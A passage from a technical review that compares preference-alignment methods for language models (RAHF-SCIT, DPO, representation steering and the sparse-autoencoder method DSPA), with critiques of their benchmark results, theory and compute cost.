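In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences through Representation Engineering*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) were concerned that a model that has not yet been aligned may not represent "an answer people prefer" clearly enough for RepE to extract it. Their framework, RAHF (representation alignment from human feedback), therefore first teaches the model to distinguish preferred answers from others. One version, SCIT (single-model contrastive instruction tuning), has three stages.

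*Learning the distinction.* Liu and colleagues wrote two instructions. One tells the model to be a good, respectful and honest assistant, and the other tells it to be a bad, disrespectful and dishonest one. They paired chosen answers with the good instruction and rejected answers with the bad one, then trained the model with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum \log\sigma\big(\log\pi(y \mid p, x) - \log\pi(y \mid p^{*}, x)\big)$$

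where $p$ is the instruction that goes with answer $y$ and $p^{*}$ is the opposite one. The published formula has a further term for imitating the answer, which the experiments left out. DPO compares two answers to the same prompt, whereas this loss compares the same answer under two instructions. After training, the good instruction makes chosen answers more likely and the bad instruction makes rejected ones more likely.

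The trained model processes each prompt and answer twice, once with each instruction. Subtracting one run's activations from the other's gives a difference $v$ for every token. Because the answer is identical in both runs, the tokens line up and the difference reflects only the instruction. PaLRS, by contrast, compares answers that may differ in length, vocabulary and subject matter.

*Training the adapters.* Liu and colleagues then added LoRA adapters to the base model and trained them to shift its activations by $\alpha v$:

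$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \big\| A_{\text{LoRA}} - (A_{\text{base}} + \alpha v) \big\|$$

Here $A_{\text{LoRA}}$ and $A_{\text{base}}$ are the activations with and without the adapters. The experiments used every second layer between 10 and 20 (of 32), an $\alpha$ of 5, and 500 updates with 16 examples per update. Since $v$ differs between tokens and between answers, the adapters can learn a shift that depends on the text.

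RAHF-SCIT counts as a weight-updating method because its first and third stages train weights with backward passes. Activations only supply the training target. At inference, the adapters produce the shift without an added vector, so the model uses about the same compute as before. Changing $\alpha$ requires retraining the adapters, whereas a developer using PaLRS only has to change one number.

Subtraction can also work directly on weights. In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained one model with DPO on a set of triples and another on the same triples with the labels swapped. They then added the difference between the two models' weights to the starting model. This requires two DPO runs, so it saves no training compute.

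The original RAHF experiments used Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on HH-RLHF and then aligned on UltraFeedback. GPT-4 judged the answers, and AlpacaEval did not yet correct for their length.

| Method | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on chosen answers | 73.5% | 4.77 |
| RLHF with PPO | 44.7% | 4.78 |
| DPO | 83.7% | 5.68 |
| RAHF-Dual (separate models for chosen and rejected answers) | 87.0% | 5.74 |
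| RAHF-SCIT | 87.4% | 5.51 |

*Source: Liu and colleagues.*

RAHF-SCIT beat DPO on AlpacaEval but not on MT-Bench. Six volunteers, who compared 100 dialogues each, preferred RAHF-SCIT's answer 41% of the time and DPO's 21%, and called the rest ties. Their judgments are better evidence than the AlpacaEval lead, which longer answers could have inflated.

The baselines may have been weak. RLHF scored far below simple imitation on AlpacaEval, which suggests a failed run. The LoRA learning rate for DPO was also one-fifteenth of the rate for RAHF-SCIT, although the two methods use different losses and may work best at different rates.

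Teaching the distinction first seemed to matter, since adapters trained to reproduce RepE differences without that stage scored only 4.41 on MT-Bench. But the stage needs preference data, and Liu and colleagues had tens of thousands of triples. A model trained on only 250 may learn a much less reliable distinction, and the adapters would then reproduce its errors.

### What a fixed shift does to open-ended answers

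The main objection to difference-in-means steering is that it applies the same direction to every token, whether or not that direction suits the prompt. Wolf and colleagues mathematically analyzed the resulting trade-off between alignment and helpfulness. They defined alignment as how much more often a model behaves as desired than not, and helpfulness as the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question. Their bounds imply that, for small steering vectors, alignment rises in proportion to the vector's length, while helpfulness falls in proportion to its square.

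A vector aimed at a behaviour consistently favours answers that show the behaviour. On unrelated questions it acts more like noise, raising the scores of some wrong answers and lowering those of others. These changes roughly cancel while they are small, leaving a loss that grows with the square of the vector's length. If a short vector raises alignment by 5 points and lowers helpfulness by 1, one twice as long raises alignment by about 10 points and lowers helpfulness by 4, and one four times as long raises alignment by about 20 and lowers helpfulness by 16.

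Wolf and colleagues found both trends when they steered models towards or away from harmful and racist answers and tested them on knowledge questions and coding. But their proof assumes that a line can separate good answers from bad ones in activation space. That assumption is more plausible for racism than for general quality.

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, tested the assumption on UltraFeedback. They trained linear classifiers on Gemma 2 2B's final activations for each answer to distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones. The classifier for the best layer was 54.75% accurate on held-out answers, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifiers classified each answer separately, which is harder than comparing two answers to the same prompt, but the result still suggests that no single direction captures much of what UltraFeedback's raters preferred.

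They also tried a fixed vector, the mean difference over 1,000 triples, and measured its effect on the SimPO loss:

| Method | SimPO loss on validation triples |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.99 |
| Fixed vector, best strength | 5.64 |
| Small trained network that picks a shift for each token | 2.58 |
| Full SimPO training | 2.19 |

*Source: Ferrao and colleagues.*

On these figures, the fixed vector achieved 28% of the loss reduction from full training, and the input-dependent shift achieved 92%. The 28% may be too high. The loss was 5.69 at a strength of 0.1 and 5.64 at a strength of 2. If the vector caused most of the drop from 6.99, a twentyfold increase in strength should have changed the loss far more. A difference in how Ferrao and colleagues measured the starting model could explain the drop from 6.99 to 5.69, in which case the vector had almost no effect.

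However, a lower preference loss does not guarantee a better model, and flexible methods can do more harm as well as more good. The trained network reduced the model's GSM8K score from 53% to 7%, and full SimPO training reduced it to 4%.

A fixed direction suits some preferences better than others. In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) trained adapters whose effect varies with context and compared their average shift with the mean-difference vector for 150 concepts. The two agreed most closely for broad changes, such as switching language or output format, and less for changes such as how to frame an argument, where the right adjustment depends on the preceding text. A vector may therefore work better for a user who always wants bullet points than for one who wants more persuasive essays.

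Short-answer benchmarks can miss this kind of damage. When Liu and colleagues raised RAHF-SCIT's $\alpha$ from 5 to 10, its average on six mostly multiple-choice benchmarks rose from 57.3% to 57.7%, but its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 87.4% to 67.5%. The model only has to rank a few given answers in a multiple-choice test, whereas in open-ended writing it produces hundreds of tokens, and a small distortion at each one affects all those that follow.

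This makes PaLRS's own safety checks less reassuring. La Cava and Tagarelli found average changes of about 1% or less on five general benchmarks for most models, and a drop of 3.2% at worst, but all five benchmarks are multiple-choice. Steering at a strength of 1 lowered every model's maths and coding scores, and some models' scores began to fall at 0.4 to 0.6.

### How far DPO itself is a steering vector

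A fixed shift would be less of a handicap if DPO did much the same thing. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) suggested early on that it might, in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They used DPO to make GPT-2 less toxic and found that the weights barely changed. The parts of the network that promote toxic words remained, but DPO had learned a small offset, spread over many layers, that kept activations away from the regions that trigger those parts. Subtracting a toxicity direction from the last layer achieved 85% of DPO's reduction in toxicity.

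Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, made a much stronger claim, that DPO's effect is close to adding a single vector. Their argument begins with how a model scores the next token. Each token $y$ has an output vector $e_y$, and its score is the product of that vector with the final activation $h$. For two candidate tokens,

$$\log\pi(y_w \mid x) - \log\pi(y_l \mid x) = \langle h,\ e_{y_w} - e_{y_l}\rangle$$

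The most direct way to widen the gap is to move $h$ along $e_{y_w} - e_{y_l}$.

They then compared final-layer activations before and after DPO, mainly in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. For most prompts, the shift had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with the average shift. Adding a preference vector to the original model improved its judged alignment up to a point, and subtracting the average shift from the DPO model nearly restored the original model's behaviour.

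The derivation does not establish a common direction because, as Jafari and colleagues point out, the direction depends on the two tokens. A triple whose answers diverge at "Yes" and "No" gives a different direction from one whose answers diverge at "Sure" and "Sorry". For longer answers, the formula holds exactly only at the first token where they differ.

Even at a cosine of 0.94, the part of the shift outside the shared direction is 34% as long as the whole shift, and it could contain the adjustments that make an answer suit its prompt. The measurements also come from the final layer's response to prompts, so they provide little evidence about what DPO changes halfway through a long answer.

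Tests on more models give mixed results even for toxicity, a case that should favour the single-vector view. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO with subtracting one toxicity direction at a strength chosen to preserve text quality.

| Model | Toxicity: start | Toxicity: one direction | Toxicity: DPO | Share of DPO's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.310 | 0.210 | 70% |
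| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.335 | 0.241 | 63% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.260 | 0.245 | 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.350 | 0.191 | 50% |

*Source: Yang and colleagues; shares calculated from their scores.*

DPO made small changes to neurons throughout the network, about half of which reduced toxicity while the rest increased it. Yang and colleagues matched or beat DPO without training by adjusting many neurons separately, according to whether each pushed towards or away from toxicity. On Llama, this gave the same toxicity score as DPO, but the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped less with the originals. One concept can therefore explain much of DPO's effect on toxicity, but a single shift at one layer often cannot reproduce that effect.

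Even if DPO did amount to one vector, a developer with 250 triples would still have to find it. Raina and colleagues trained a model with DPO first, then calculated the average shift. PaLRS and the fixed vector that Ferrao and colleagues tested are instead derived from the difference between existing answers, which includes differences unrelated to preference. The resulting directions may not match the DPO shift, and the fixed vector's small effect on UltraFeedback suggests that they do not for general preferences.

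## Steering with sparse features chosen for each prompt

Wedgwood and colleagues introduced DSPA, which is more selective than a fixed steering vector. For each prompt, it picks a few components of the model's activations and weakens them only at tokens where they are active. The components come from a sparse autoencoder.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single number in a language model's activation rarely has a clear meaning, because a model represents far more concepts than it has numbers to hold them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to separate the concepts. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list of feature values $f$, and its decoder turns the list back into an approximate activation $\hat h$:

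$$f = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\phi$ replaces low values with zero. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and $b$ so that $\hat h$ stays close to $h$ while as few features as possible are active (above zero). It needs text but no preference labels.

The SAEs in DSPA have 16,384 features. Using similar SAEs, Ferrao and colleagues counted an average of 73 active features per token for Gemma-2-2B and 130 for Gemma-2-9B. Many of those are only weakly active. *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) found fewer than 50 with significant values in Gemma-2-2B.

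Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. If only features 12 and 340 are active, with values of 3 and 0.5, then $\hat h$ is three times feature 12's direction plus half of feature 340's, plus a constant. To steer, researchers change a feature's value and add the resulting change in $\hat h$ to the original activation.

Some features are much better for steering than others. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which detect something in the text, from output features, which influence the next words. Strongly amplifying an early-layer feature that responds to the word "primary" made Gemma 2 just repeat "school". Amplifying a late-layer feature for hair at a suitable strength produced coherent sentences about hair. Input features typically appeared in the first half of the model and output features in the last third.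 Wedgwood and colleagues therefore use two SAEs, one in an early layer to read the prompt and one in a later layer to change the answer.

### The DSPA algorithm

A developer carries out the first three steps once, using the preference triples. The other three happen for each new prompt.

1. *Activation densities.* For each training prompt $x$, calculate $\rho_i(x)$, the share of its tokens on which input feature $i$ is active. For each answer $y$, calculate $\tilde\rho_j(x,y)$, the share of the answer's tokens on which output feature $j$ is active.
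2. *Prompt gates.* Give each input feature a threshold, set at a chosen percentile of its densities across the training prompts. The gate $g_i(x)$ is 1 (open) if the density reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise.
3. *The conditional-difference map.* For every pair of an input feature and an output feature, average the difference in density between chosen and rejected answers, counting only prompts with an open gate:

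$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} g_i(x_k)\,\big[\tilde\rho_j(x_k, y_{w,k}) - \tilde\rho_j(x_k, y_{l,k})\big]$$

4. *Scoring.* For a new prompt, take the 32 input features with the highest densities and add up their rows of $A$. This gives every output feature a score.
5. *Selection.* Pick the 16 output features with the lowest scores. These are the ones most associated with rejected answers to prompts of this kind.
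6. *Suppression.* At each token, encode the activation with the output SAE and find the largest feature value, $M$. Subtract $0.2M$ from each selected feature that is active, stopping at zero. Decode the changes and add them to the activation.

About 0.2% of the full map's 268 million entries are enough, since the rest are too small to affect the selection. None of the steps uses gradients.

DSPA can also strengthen the highest-scoring features, but Wedgwood and colleagues found suppression alone more reliable. A suppressed feature can't go below zero, while a strengthened one has no upper limit and can become far too strong.

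A small example has two prompt features, "asks for instructions" and "asks something personal", and three output features. In the first triple, the filler feature is active on 2 of the chosen answer's 20 tokens and 5 of the rejected answer's 10. Its densities are 0.1 and 0.5, so the difference is −0.4.

| Triple | Open gates | Filler phrases | First-person opinions | List items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
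| 1 | Instructions | −0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | Instructions | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | Personal | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | Both | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |

Adding up the triples with each gate open and dividing by four gives the map:

| | Filler phrases | First-person opinions | List items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | −0.15 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| Personal | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0 |

Suppose DSPA suppresses only one feature per prompt. It suppresses the filler-phrase feature when the prompt requests instructions and the first-person-opinion feature when the prompt asks a personal question. If a prompt does both, the feature scores are −0.10, −0.25 and 0.10, so DSPA again suppresses the opinion feature, which has the lowest score.

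Now the model answers a request for instructions, and at one token the three output features have values of 3, 0 and 10. The largest is 10, so the filler feature falls by 2, from 3 to 1. If its value had been 1.5, it would have fallen to zero. If it had been inactive, DSPA would have made no change at that token.

### Results with the full dataset

Wedgwood and colleagues tested DSPA with all 61,000 UltraFeedback triples. They compared it with DPO, a dense RepE direction, an SAE method that edits the same features for every prompt (static SAE), and adding an instruction to the prompt.

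| Method | Gemma-2-2B: MT-Bench | Gemma-2-2B: AlpacaEval | Gemma-2-9B: MT-Bench | Gemma-2-9B: AlpacaEval | Qwen3-8B: MT-Bench | Qwen3-8B: AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.91 | 17.5% | 4.39 | 21.1% | 4.12 | 13.5% |
| DSPA | 4.39 | 19.3% | 5.02 | 20.0% | 4.86 | 17.8% |
| DPO | 4.36 | 15.8% | 5.05 | 17.4% | 5.52 | 24.6% |
| RepE | 4.32 | 16.9% | 4.36 | 18.9% | 4.48 | 13.0% |
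| Static SAE | 3.49 | 9.3% | 4.33 | 13.6% | 3.24 | 8.6% |
| Prompting | 3.84 | 15.3% | 4.60 | 22.5% | 3.88 | 11.7% |

*Averages over three sets of generated answers. Source: Wedgwood and colleagues.*

DSPA improved MT-Bench scores on all three models and outscored every other method that leaves the weights unchanged. On AlpacaEval, it raised the scores of two models, but on Gemma-2-9B it scored slightly below the starting model, and prompting did best.

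DSPA roughly tied with DPO on MT-Bench for the two Gemma models, but these DPO runs were probably weak, since both lowered the AlpacaEval score. On Qwen3-8B, where DPO clearly worked, DSPA achieved only 53% of DPO's gain on MT-Bench and 39% on AlpacaEval. The choice of layer might have held DSPA back on this model. Its output SAE was at layer 18 of 36, whereas the Gemma ones were close to the end. Arad and colleagues found that features around the middle of Gemma 2 were poor at influencing the output.

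AlpacaEval is a fairer test of DSPA than MT-Bench. Wedgwood and colleagues used MT-Bench, with a cheaper judge, to compare layers, steering strengths and numbers of features, and chose the strength partly from those results. Tuning and testing on the same 80 questions may have inflated the MT-Bench scores. The MT-Bench gains were also uneven. On Gemma-2-2B, roleplay rose by 2.6 points and writing by 1.9, while the other six categories fell slightly overall. On Gemma-2-9B, all eight categories improved.

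DSPA barely changed scores on five multiple-choice benchmarks, where the largest drop was 0.7 points. This is weak evidence that it does no harm, because static SAE steering left multiple-choice scores equally stable but cut Gemma-2-2B's AlpacaEval score by almost half. A test that requires the model to write out its reasoning would be more informative. When Ferrao and colleagues trained a network to steer SAE features in Gemma-2-9B, the model's score on the GSM8K maths problems fell from 76% to zero, while a fully trained SimPO model scored 78%. DSPA makes smaller changes and may avoid this drop, but Wedgwood and colleagues did not test it on GSM8K.

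### How much the selection depends on the prompt

Wedgwood and colleagues say static SAE steering failed because it uses a fixed set of features. But DSPA's selection may not vary much between prompts either. On the first-turn questions of MT-Bench, the 16 features that DSPA suppressed in Gemma-2-9B for each prompt all came from the same list of 50.

The algorithm has two properties that could make prompts look alike. It describes a new prompt by its 32 densest features, which favours features that are active in almost any text. And if an input feature is absent from most training prompts, its threshold can be zero. Every prompt reaches that threshold, so the gate is always open and the feature's row in the map is the average difference over all triples.

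The comparison with static SAE steering can't isolate the effect of choosing features for each prompt, because the two methods also used different steering strengths (0.5 and 0.2). A cleaner test would suppress the same 16 features for every prompt and keep the rest of DSPA unchanged. If that worked as well, the benefit would come from the gentle, token-by-token suppression, and the map would be unnecessary.

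The source of the preferences also made little difference. Wedgwood and colleagues built maps from 1,000 pairs in each of two other datasets, PRISM and LMSYS Chatbot Arena. With the cheaper judge, Gemma-2-9B scored 3.55 using PRISM and 3.43 using Chatbot Arena, compared with 3.48 using UltraFeedback. These datasets may reflect the same broad preferences about style.

### What the suppressed features represent

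SAEs let a developer look up which features a method changes. Wedgwood and colleagues summed each output feature's column in the Gemma-2-9B map and selected the features with the 50 lowest and 50 highest totals. They then used the language model gpt-5-mini to describe and categorize each feature from examples of text that activated it.

| Category | 50 features to suppress | 50 features to strengthen | 50 random features |
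|---|---|---|---|
| Discourse (managing the conversation) | 34 | 28 | 15 |
| Content (topics and meaning) | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| Grammatical words | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Structure (position and formatting) | 1 | 5 | 6 |

*Source: Wedgwood and colleagues.*

The features to suppress include those for filler phrases, polite openings and first-person statements. Changing them can affect more than tone. When asked for a travel blog post about Hawaii, the starting model began by explaining how it would write one, while the steered model wrote a draft. The polite-openings feature was active at that point, but Wedgwood and colleagues chose the example by hand, and it doesn't prove that this feature caused the difference.

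Only one of the features was directly about safety. It responds to questions or statements about illegal or harmful activities, and DSPA suppresses it. Suppressing it could make the model less likely to write harmful text, or less likely to recognise a harmful request. Wedgwood and colleagues did not run safety benchmarks, so a gain in DSPA's scores is little evidence about the model's safety.

Ferrao and colleagues also found that UltraFeedback mostly rewards presentation. The preference loss rose from 2.58 to 5.12 when they switched off their trained network's changes to style features in Gemma-2-2B, but only to 2.63 when they switched off its changes to features about ethics, safety and honesty. But their style features were mainly about formatting and lists, while DSPA's were mainly conversational.

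The descriptions are too unreliable to support finer conclusions. Features about politeness appear on both lists. In the original SAE, before Wedgwood and colleagues fine-tuned it on HH-RLHF, gpt-5-mini described the harmful-activities feature as hedging language. A description based on the text that activates a feature can also be wrong about how the feature affects the model's output. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Michael A., 2026) steered with features that seemed to represent an AI model's disclaimers about itself. At some strengths, they instead produced a contemplative voice in a Qwen model and a collective "we" in a Gemma model.

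### Does the theory explain why 100 triples are enough?

On Gemma-2-2B, DSPA's MT-Bench score stayed fairly stable as the number of triples fell to 100. Wedgwood and colleagues connect this with a statistical bound. For one input feature, take the $N_i$ triples whose gate is open and measure the average density difference of each of the $d$ output features. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all $d$ averages are within

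$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2d/\delta)}{N_i}}$$

of their true values. With 16,384 features and 95% confidence ($\delta$ = 0.05), the bound works out as follows:

| Triples with an open gate | Maximum error |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.52 |
| 250 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 |
| 61,000 | 0.02 |

The differences lie between −1 and 1, and most are much closer to 0. If about 130 of 16,384 features are active at each token, the average density is 0.8%. An error of 0.52 would be about 65 times that density. Even that figure requires the gate to be open for all 100 triples, and usually it would be open for fewer. The bound therefore can't explain DSPA's stability at N = 100.

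The estimates may still be good, because the bound allows for differences that swing between −1 and 1 from one triple to the next. If a feature's difference typically varied by only 0.05, the average over 100 triples would have a standard error of 0.005. Many errors in the map would also be harmless, because they wouldn't change which 16 features DSPA selects. Wedgwood and colleagues plausibly suggest that averages for common conversational features stabilize quickly. This could be checked directly by building maps from several random sets of 100 triples and comparing the resulting selections.

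The rest of the theory concerns what the map measures. Wedgwood and colleagues assume that the effects of different prompt features on preferences add up, and show that in this case

$$A^{\top} = c\,\Sigma B M$$

Here $c$ is a constant, and $B$ contains the effect of each prompt feature on the preference for each output feature, which is what a developer wants to know. But the map mixes $B$ with $\Sigma$, which describes how output features vary together, and $M$, which describes how often prompt gates open together. For example, if two gates always open together, their rows in the map are identical, even if only one of the features matters.

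The formula suggests two corrections: "de-mixing" to undo $M$ and "whitening" to undo $\Sigma$. Neither improved the scores. With the cheaper judge, plain DSPA scored 2.97 on Gemma-2-2B, and the corrected versions scored 2.85 to 2.86. On Gemma-2-9B, plain DSPA scored 3.48 and the corrected versions 3.17 to 3.46. Wedgwood and colleagues found only weak support for the assumption that effects are additive, and they present the theory as a rationale for the design rather than an exact description of real activations.

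They also prove that suppressing the lowest-scoring features is the best choice if suppression reduces every feature's density by the same amount, but real features are less uniform. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) found that an SAE can split one concept among several similar features, which may have very different scores but similar effects on the output. A rule that takes only the most extreme scores can miss some of them. The paper's method also considers a feature's neighbours, and it improved several SAE steering methods. Wedgwood and colleagues' selection rule could also miss such features.

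### The cost per generated token

DSPA adds computation to every answer, most of it in the output SAE's encoder. Gemma-2-9B's activations have 3,584 numbers and the SAE has 16,384 features, so encoding one activation takes about 2 × 3,584 × 16,384 FLOPs, or 117 million. Decoding the changes to 16 features takes only about 0.1 million. The model uses about 18 billion FLOPs per token, so steering adds about 0.65%. It adds about 1.4% for Gemma-2-2B, which is smaller but has an SAE of the same width.

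Nearly all of this goes to finding $M$, the largest feature value, which requires encoding all 16,384 features. With a fixed step size, DSPA would need to encode only the 16 selected ones.

The input SAE adds a similar amount of compute for each prompt token. DPO adds none at this stage, so although DSPA takes less compute to prepare, its total eventually catches up with DPO's as queries accumulate. For Gemma-2-9B, with prompts and answers of 1,000 tokens, the totals would be equal after about 210,000 queries if both methods had used 250 triples, and after about 51 million if they had used 61,000. The added time also depends on how efficiently the software can interrupt the model at each token to edit its activations.

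### Do simpler methods beat SAE steering?

The main evidence against SAE steering comes from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing ways of controlling a model. The task is to answer ordinary instructions while bringing in a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A judge rates each answer from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that gets a zero on any of them scores zero overall.

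Across 500 concepts and two sizes of Gemma 2, prompting scored 0.894 on average, LoRA 0.615, difference-in-means steering 0.239 and SAE steering 0.165. LoRA beat both steering methods with only 72 example answers per concept, so having little data doesn't by itself favour steering.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor feature descriptions partly explain the SAE result. Later studies improved the score by choosing features more carefully. Arad and colleagues kept only features that strongly raised the probability of related words. On Gemma-2-9B, this increased the SAE score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. LoRA scored about 0.6 and prompting about 1.07. But dropping weak features also removes their concepts from the evaluation, so the new SAE scores cover an easier set of concepts than the LoRA and prompting scores.

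Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched features to the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts and chose a separate strength for each feature. For several forums, SAE steering then did about as well as AxBench's LoRA, but still worse than prompting. That LoRA baseline was weak. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), LoRA scored 0.914 on AxBench with Gemma-2-2B after a search over four learning rates, compared with 0.64 originally.

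SAE steering has beaten prompting on a narrower task, getting Gemma-2-9B to ask a particular type of question about a topic, such as one about causes or alternatives. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) built steering vectors from how often features are active, much as DSPA does, and they outperformed a written instruction on five of seven question types. However, the method needed at least 10,000 examples of each type, and the reported scores use whichever steering strength worked best in the test.

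AxBench's problem with feature descriptions doesn't affect DSPA's performance, because DSPA selects features from preference data and uses the descriptions only for the audit. The strength of prompting is a more serious concern. In Wedgwood and colleagues' experiments, prompting lowered both scores on two of the three models, but these models had received only basic fine-tuning on HH-RLHF and started with low MT-Bench scores. Wu and colleagues used the official instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2, which follow written instructions better. Prompting would probably compete better with DSPA on models like those, and it needs no preference triples.

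## Four methods compared on 250 preference triples

The main argument for DSPA is that it works with little data. To test this, Wedgwood and colleagues compared four methods on the same 250 triples from binarized UltraFeedback. DSPA used the triples to build its map, DPO to train the model's weights, RepE to find dense steering directions, and RAHF-SCIT to train adapters that reproduce activation differences. All four methods started from the same models, which had undergone SFT on HH-RLHF.

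### Scores with 250 triples

| Method | Gemma-2-2B: MT-Bench | Gemma-2-2B: AlpacaEval | Gemma-2-9B: MT-Bench | Gemma-2-9B: AlpacaEval | Qwen3-8B: MT-Bench | Qwen3-8B: AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.91 | 17.5% | 4.39 | 21.1% | 4.12 | 13.5% |
| DSPA | 3.95 | 16.8% | 4.82 | 21.3% | 4.69 | 18.2% |
| RAHF-SCIT | 3.71 | 19.1% | 4.63 | 22.6% | 4.52 | 23.5% |
| DPO | 3.91 | 15.4% | 4.10 | 16.5% | 4.34 | 16.8% |
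| RepE | 3.97 | 15.8% | 4.47 | 20.6% | 4.51 | 14.3% |

*Averages over three sets of generated answers. Source: Wedgwood and colleagues.*

DSPA had the highest MT-Bench score on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, while RAHF-SCIT had the highest AlpacaEval score on all three models. On Gemma-2-2B, no method clearly improved on the starting model's MT-Bench score.

Wedgwood and colleagues say that DSPA and RAHF-SCIT both outperform DPO and RepE when data are scarce. The AlpacaEval scores support this on every model. The MT-Bench scores support it less well, because RAHF-SCIT came last on Gemma-2-2B and beat RepE by only 0.01 on Qwen3-8B.

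Some of these gaps are too small to show reliably which method is better. Each MT-Bench score averages 480 grades (80 questions, two turns and three sets of answers). If a model's grade for the same question typically varies by 1.5 points between attempts, the gap between two methods has a standard error of about 0.1. DSPA's leads over RAHF-SCIT, 0.19 on Gemma-2-9B and 0.17 on Qwen3-8B, are just under twice that. The averages also don't capture how much the results depend on which 250 triples are chosen. The choice of triples noticeably affected SPA's results even with 2,000 of them.

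The two benchmarks may disagree because each is biased towards a different method. Wedgwood and colleagues chose DSPA's settings using MT-Bench questions. They didn't use AlpacaEval for this, but its judge may favour longer answers. Their length check compared DSPA only with the starting models, so it can't show whether RAHF-SCIT won because its answers were longer. They acknowledge that such checks are no substitute for human raters or for a judge that controls for length and style.

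With 250 triples, RAHF-SCIT raised Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval win rate by 10.0 percentage points, which is 90% of the gain that DPO achieved with all 61,000 triples. On MT-Bench, it achieved only 29% of DPO's full-data gain.

RAHF-SCIT also lowered some scores on other tests. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of picking the most plausible continuation of a passage, it lowered Gemma-2-2B's score by 5.4 points and Gemma-2-9B's by 3.8. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it lowered Gemma-2-2B's score by 2.1 points. DSPA stayed within a point of the starting models' scores on both tests. On Qwen3-8B, RAHF-SCIT caused no such losses and gained 7.3 points on TruthfulQA, a test of avoiding common misconceptions.

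### How much of the full-data gain remains

A data-efficient method should keep most of its improvement with fewer triples. This table shows how much each method improves on the starting model's MT-Bench score when it uses all 61,000 triples and when it uses 250. Wedgwood and colleagues give no full-data scores for RAHF-SCIT.

| Method and model | Gain with 61,000 triples | Gain with 250 triples | Share kept |
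|---|---|---|---|
| DSPA, Gemma-2-2B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 8% |
| DSPA, Gemma-2-9B | 0.63 | 0.43 | 68% |
| DSPA, Qwen3-8B | 0.74 | 0.57 | 77% |
| DPO, Gemma-2-2B | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0% |
| DPO, Gemma-2-9B | 0.66 | −0.29 | None (worse than the start) |
| DPO, Qwen3-8B | 1.40 | 0.22 | 16% |
| RepE, Gemma-2-2B | 0.41 | 0.06 | 15% |
| RepE, Gemma-2-9B | −0.03 | 0.08 | No full-data gain to keep |
| RepE, Qwen3-8B | 0.36 | 0.39 | 108% |

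*Calculated from the scores that Wedgwood and colleagues report.*

DSPA kept most of its gain on the two larger models and almost none on the smallest. These shares are rough, because an error of 0.1 in the restricted score would move DSPA's share by 14 to 21 percentage points, but an error that size would not explain the gap between 8% and 77%.

On Gemma-2-2B, DSPA's score fell from 4.39 with the full data to 3.95 with 250 triples. This drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that DSPA's averages stabilize with few triples. If 250 were enough to identify the right features, the score should have stayed close to 4.39. RepE, which also relies on averages over triples, lost nearly as much on this model. Perhaps the sample was unrepresentative, or the smaller model's activations differ less consistently between chosen and rejected answers.

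The amount of data made little difference to DSPA's AlpacaEval scores on the larger models. DSPA scored slightly higher with 250 triples than with 61,000 on both Gemma-2-9B (21.3% against 20.0%) and Qwen3-8B (18.2% against 17.8%). It may therefore need few triples partly because it gains little from more. DPO did benefit from more data on Qwen3-8B, where its win rate rose from 16.8% with 250 triples to 24.6% with 61,000.

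### The sweep down to 100 triples

Wedgwood and colleagues also varied N on Gemma-2-2B. DSPA's MT-Bench score stayed stable down to N = 100, while RAHF-SCIT's fell sharply.

At N = 250, DSPA's score was already within 0.04 of the starting model's, so it had little benefit left to lose with fewer triples. A stable score below N = 250 therefore means that DSPA did no harm, but it isn't evidence that DSPA kept its benefit.

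DSPA's design also limits how far the score can fall. It weakens at most 16 features at a time, by a limited amount, however few triples went into the map. Even a map full of errors might therefore change the model only slightly. A useful control would swap the chosen and rejected labels at random before building the map. If DSPA scored about the same with those labels, its stability would not depend on people's preferences.

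For RAHF-SCIT, the sweep changes the length of training as well as the amount of data. Wedgwood and colleagues reduced the number of updates in the method's adapter-training stage in proportion to N, to avoid overfitting. The formula in their compute estimate gives 0.02N updates, or five at N = 250 and two at N = 100, while Liu and colleagues used 500. A sharp decline could therefore come from too little training instead of too little data.

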